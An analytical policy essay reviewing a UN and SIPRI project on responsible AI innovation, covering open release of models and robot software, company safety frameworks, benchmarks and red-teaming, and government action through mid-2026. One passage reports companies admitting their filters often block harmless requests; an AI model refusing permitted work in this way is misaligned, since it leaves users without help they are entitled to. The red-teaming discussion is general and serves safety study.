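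The case for limits begins with real examples. The Robot Operating System now has a military version. Both the US and Chinese militaries have reportedly used Llama, Meta's downloadable language models. The Islamic State combined commercial drones with open-source control software. Righetti and Boulanin argue that misuse is in one respect easier in robotics than in nuclear or biological research, because a motivated individual can build a crude mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts. This seems right about the likelihood of misuse but doesn't account for its severity, since a nuclear weapon would do far more damage.

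Segun covers a wider range of dangers, including propaganda, cyberattacks and help with weapons, but with weaker evidence. Segun cites more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism collected from terrorists and violent extremists, but concedes that these groups may not have used open-source models. The post also wrongly lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source. Part of the evidence therefore concerns generative AI in general, and closing open models would not remove that part of the problem.

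A decision about a release should be based on the *additional* risk it creates, which may be very small if similar software is already available but could be large if the release is the first of its kind. Teams are not asked to compare a release with what is already available, either in the slides or by Righetti and Boulanin, and this is a significant gap. The comparison is also easy to abuse. Günzel's fellow students used to say "if I don't do it, someone else will", which is sometimes true, but a person who wants to go ahead will nearly always find it convincing.

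The strongest part of Righetti and Boulanin's approach is that they don't treat openness as all or nothing. Their options include:

- leaving dangerous details out of a paper
- releasing the work in stages and watching for misuse
- giving access only to trusted researchers or organisations
- publishing a version with fewer capabilities
- attaching a licence that prohibits certain uses

These measures vary widely in strength. A licence gives a developer grounds to refuse updates or perhaps to sue, but it is unlikely to deter an armed group. Staged release helps only if someone monitors each stage and is willing to stop the release. Controlled access is stronger, and Righetti and Boulanin point out that gene synthesis companies already ask customers who they are and what they want to do.

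The objection about inequality is also most serious for controlled access. Boulanin and colleagues warn that restrictions could antagonise states that feel left behind. Restrictions could also widen the gap between universities. If developers share their work only with people they trust, a well-known laboratory in California will easily get access, while a student in Iran or Syria may get none. Students from both countries attended the project's workshops. Righetti and Boulanin also warn that laboratories, companies or governments could use security as an excuse to close off their research.

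The inequality argument suggests that limits on release should be narrow, but it doesn't justify releasing everything, since people in poorer countries may also suffer most if an armed group obtains a dangerous tool. A developer can hold back one dangerous capability and publish the rest, and can judge applicants by their plans and safeguards instead of their nationality. The argument also means that the people who decide on access should not all come from countries that already have the technology.

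Righetti and Boulanin propose that robotics organisations sort work into four levels of risk. Low-risk work would need no screening, medium-risk work some screening, and high-risk work further safeguards. Mainstream journals and conferences would refuse work with unacceptable risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system for advanced AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, with tiers of release that depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release such models. Without one, two careful teams can follow the same three steps with similar models and reach opposite decisions, and the more permissive team's decision will determine what everyone else can download.

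## How the project was received and what it found about AI developers

The handbook can prevent harm only if developers read it and are free enough to act on it. There is very little evidence on whether they read it, but more on how free they are to act, because the project's staff spent much of three years asking companies and universities how they deal with misuse.

### What the organisers reported

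In July 2025, Ovink and Palayer spoke at AI for Good, a UN summit in Geneva, with Vivianne Manlai, a former SIPRI intern. They argued that change has to start with educating AI practitioners. UNODA puts their audience at over 200, and SIPRI says the summit drew more than 11,000 people in total. SIPRI dates the talk to 8 July, about three weeks before the handbook's official publication date, so few listeners can have read it.

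In the autumn, Ovink spoke to more specialised audiences, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly*. On 27 September, at a robotics conference in Seoul, Google DeepMind and Seoul National University hosted a session on general-purpose models that can control many kinds of robot. The speakers discussed misuse along with bias, fairness and oversight. On 13 October, Ovink discussed responsible practices and risk management with researchers at Princeton University's programme on Science and Global Security. The roboticists in Seoul were closer to the project's intended audience than the Princeton researchers, who probably needed little persuading because their programme has worked on arms control for decades.

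The organisers could clearly attract an audience, but that isn't evidence that the project had an effect. UNODA doesn't seem to have published download figures for the handbook, which would give a rough idea of how many people opened it.

### Reactions from outside

Nobody outside the project seems to have published a review or evaluation of the handbook, and no university seems to have announced a course that uses it. The handbook is less than a year and a half old and universities change their courses slowly, so this doesn't mean it has failed. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn as universities that have made some effort to teach ethics and responsible innovation. Three of the four were already involved in the project, so they are weak evidence that its ideas have spread.

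The few outside comments concern the general idea, not the handbook. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Emerging AI governance for international security*, drew on SIPRI's 2020 study and agreed that preventing risks early could partly make up for the weaknesses of arms control. The argument rests on the "Collingridge dilemma", which holds that a technology is easy to change while its harms are still hard to foresee, but slow and expensive to change once they are obvious. This is probably the best short case for teaching developers early, though it also implies that they will often guess wrong about the harms. The education blog downes.ca commented briefly on an article about responsible AI's "ethical blind spot" on peace and security, and answered "Goodness no" to the question of whether the military should therefore oversee AI.

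Governments have also said little about the project, including those that paid for it. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025), delivered to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee three months after the handbook came out, discusses cybersecurity and military AI at length but mentions neither the project nor the handbook. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that in 2026 the EU asked a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to focus on responsible innovation, among other things. But EU officials were using that phrase long before the project began.

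The UN Secretary-General came closer to the project's message in *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2024), where he warned that people may misuse civilian AI for political disinformation, cyberattacks and terrorism. The project's organisers used nearly the same list in their call for students later that year. UNODA usually helps prepare such reports, so the warning may well have come from the same office. The AI section of the 2025 edition deals mostly with military and security uses and doesn't mention the project.

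### What large companies do

Boulanin and colleagues found that major AI companies now take misuse seriously, at least on paper. Twelve, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published safety frameworks by late 2025, and all of them treat misuse as a priority, whether for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons.

The companies mainly test their models with benchmarks and red-teaming. For a benchmark, specialists write a large set of questions with known answers, for instance on biology or cybersecurity, and the company scores the model's replies. Benchmarks take few resources to repeat and make models easy to compare, but they are a poor measure of how deep a model's knowledge goes, and the scores can be misleading if the questions were in the training data. Companies therefore also use red-teaming, sometimes with another AI system as the attacker.

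Red-teaming is slow, and the results depend heavily on who does it. OpenAI learned that even good testers can fail to anticipate how a model will be misused. Before it released its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, its testers concentrated on malware and misleading political content. They did not expect other misuse, such as spam for a dubious medical product and role-playing of racist fantasies.

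Once a company finds a risk, it can change the product or restrict its use. Chatbot makers filter harmful material out of the training data and the model's answers. They can also ask users for identification, limit the number of requests, watch for suspicious activity and cut off people who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, developed its own way to detect when someone has fitted one of its robot dogs with a weapon or fired a weapon from it.

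Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic told the project's staff that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They also admitted that they couldn't foresee every form of misuse and that their filters often block harmless requests. Outsiders can't easily check these accounts, because most companies publish only general descriptions of their tests, and their terms of use often discourage independent researchers from testing released models or make such testing practically impossible.

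Company representatives defended this secrecy at a closed meeting. They said details of tests and safeguards could help an attacker get around them, and that they preferred to share such details with one another and with government agencies. This is a good reason to withhold the exact questions in a test on biological weapons, but a poor one for withholding how many specialists took part, what result would have stopped the release, or whether an outsider checked the work.

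Company policy can also change quickly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly sped up the release of their own products, and many of OpenAI's safety staff left because they thought the company was too careless. In 2025, Meta and YouTube loosened some of their content restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Meta also no longer avoid military contracts.

This last change complicates the project's idea of misuse, which depends on what a technology's makers intend. If a company sells its model to an army, military use is no longer misuse in that sense, although it may still make a conflict worse. Governments have moved in the same direction since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The European Commission, for example, has proposed allowing dual-use projects in the EU research programme that starts in 2028.

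### Smaller companies and universities

Smaller companies told the project's staff that dual use was rarely a top priority. Large American companies can hire biologists to test a model, whereas a small company may have nobody assigned to consider misuse. This problem is particularly relevant to the EU because small and medium-sized companies make up most of Europe's AI industry. Representatives of the smaller companies asked for simple tools, such as checklists, self-assessments and basic ways to screen customers. A checklist won't catch an unfamiliar danger, but it might prompt a company to check who is buying its drone software.

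Much university research is theoretical, and doctoral students at the workshops said that it took a lot of imagination to think of harmful uses for it. Such uses are easier to foresee for applied work, such as a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm, which becomes available to armies and armed groups as soon as its author puts the code online. Large universities often have boards that can advise on such cases, but researchers usually have to approach them, and junior researchers in particular often don't.

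AI developers also have little reason to consider how their work could be misused. Universities promote researchers for publishing their work, not for withholding it, and most technical degrees don't teach students how to assess misuse. Teachers who want to add the subject may have no room in the timetable or may have to follow a curriculum set by the government.

Most of the supporting material from civil society is in English, and little of it connects AI to peace and security, except on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The handbook makes that connection, but it has not been translated. UNODA offers its website in six languages, yet the French page for the handbook links only to an English PDF. A few translated chapters would probably help students in Latin America or francophone Africa more than another event in New York.

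These findings are plausible, and several are more credible because they are unflattering to the people who supplied them. But they aren't measurements, and Boulanin and colleagues call part of their evidence anecdotal. Most of it comes from people who had agreed to discuss responsible AI, so the typical small company or robotics laboratory may well pay even less attention to misuse than the ones the researchers met.

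### The recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues address four groups:

| Group | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Academia | Set an example; discuss misuse in technical classes; reward caution through peer review, prizes and promotion; work with other disciplines |
| Industry | Explain how companies assess risks; let vetted outsiders test models without safety restrictions; support research on better tests; share good practice, including with smaller companies |
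| States | Encourage universities to teach responsible innovation; build public testing facilities; help smaller companies |
| International organisations | Raise awareness; coordinate their work; help states pool testing resources and agree on methods |

The advice on promotion is among the best because it addresses why researchers ignore misuse, not just their ignorance of it. Letting outsiders test models without safety restrictions would also help, since they could see what a model can do if its safeguards fail.

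Boulanin and colleagues want governments to make sure minimum standards apply to everyone, but their advice to states is oddly mild. Their three recommendations concern education, testing facilities and help for companies, and none would create a binding rule. The project's mandate may explain this, since the Council had ruled out new regulation. The hardest question, what should happen to a company that refuses to take part, is still unanswered.

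### Three objections

Boulanin and colleagues call responsible innovation a "collective action problem", meaning that each company gains by leaving the effort to others. A company that spends two months testing a model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer product. If a competitor skips the tests, the careful company may lose customers and the dangerous product will come out anyway. Boulanin and colleagues accept this objection to voluntary action and ask for government action coordinated between countries.

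Large companies usually prefer voluntary pledges. They argue that they have the most expertise, and that heavy regulation would stifle innovation and help rivals in countries with looser rules. Speakers represented both sides at a UN panel that the project held on 18 October 2024 for more than 60 people. According to UNODA, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, said that companies were ready to act responsibly. He pointed to their cooperation with the US government as a sign that they accepted the need for regulatory limits. Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, questioned whether innovation is inherently fragile or beneficial, and wanted robust regulatory standards to guide it.

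Events since then support Vignard's view. Three months after the panel, a new US administration revoked the executive order that had encouraged companies to work with the government on misuse, so the kind of cooperation Meserole described depended partly on who was in office. The companies' point about expertise is stronger. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the EU made its code of practice for general-purpose AI voluntary, reportedly in part because methods for assessing risks were still too immature to impose. A sensible compromise would be to require companies to test their models and disclose the results, but leave them some freedom in how they test.

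Another objection is that individual engineers have little say over what their employers release. The departures from OpenAI support this, because people who could have changed the company's decisions would have had less reason to leave. Stanley-Lockman rightly argued in 2021 that no single person or organisation can manage the risks of a technology, and that companies, universities, governments and civil society must share the work, but this doesn't help an engineer whose manager has ignored a warning. Boulanin and colleagues don't recommend legal protection for employees who report a danger, which would have been an obvious addition. Their advice better suits tenured professors, who can usually decide for themselves what to study and publish.

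The third objection is that developers who concentrate on misuse may neglect structural harms such as inequality or the gradual loss of trust in public information. Broad debates about society could also crowd out practical work against cyberattacks. Boulanin and colleagues reply that risk management is "not a zero-sum game", citing Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who argues that developers can and must deal with known and speculative risks in parallel. But they concede that a team that looks at only one set of risks won't automatically deal with the others.

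The reply holds for general habits but not for budgets, since a specialist hired to test for biological weapons isn't studying unemployment. Dividing the work would help. A company can do a lot about the misuse of its own product, but structural harms come from many products at once, so governments and international bodies are better placed to watch for them.

### Government action by mid-2026

Governments had often been slow to take up this work because responsibility for it is divided among ministries and agencies. Economics ministries typically promote responsible AI, while cybersecurity agencies, interior ministries and defence ministries each deal with some forms of misuse. The UN has a similar problem. Reviewing 2025 in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) wrote that many international discussions were still about terms and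 concerns and had not reached concrete measures. Two of the three had worked on the project, so their assessment is not independent.

Boulanin and colleagues recommended that the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI keep peace and security on its agenda, and this has partly happened. The panel's preliminary report, published in mid-2026, includes security among its themes, according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, reported that the panel presented its findings that July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for globally harmonised rules at the same meeting, according to Reuters' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up* (2026).

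In his speech, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Boulanin and colleagues also recommended work on the last two. They wanted states to pool testing resources and companies to explain how they assess risks. But the speech doesn't bind any company, and governments would still have to agree on any minimum standards for the whole industry.
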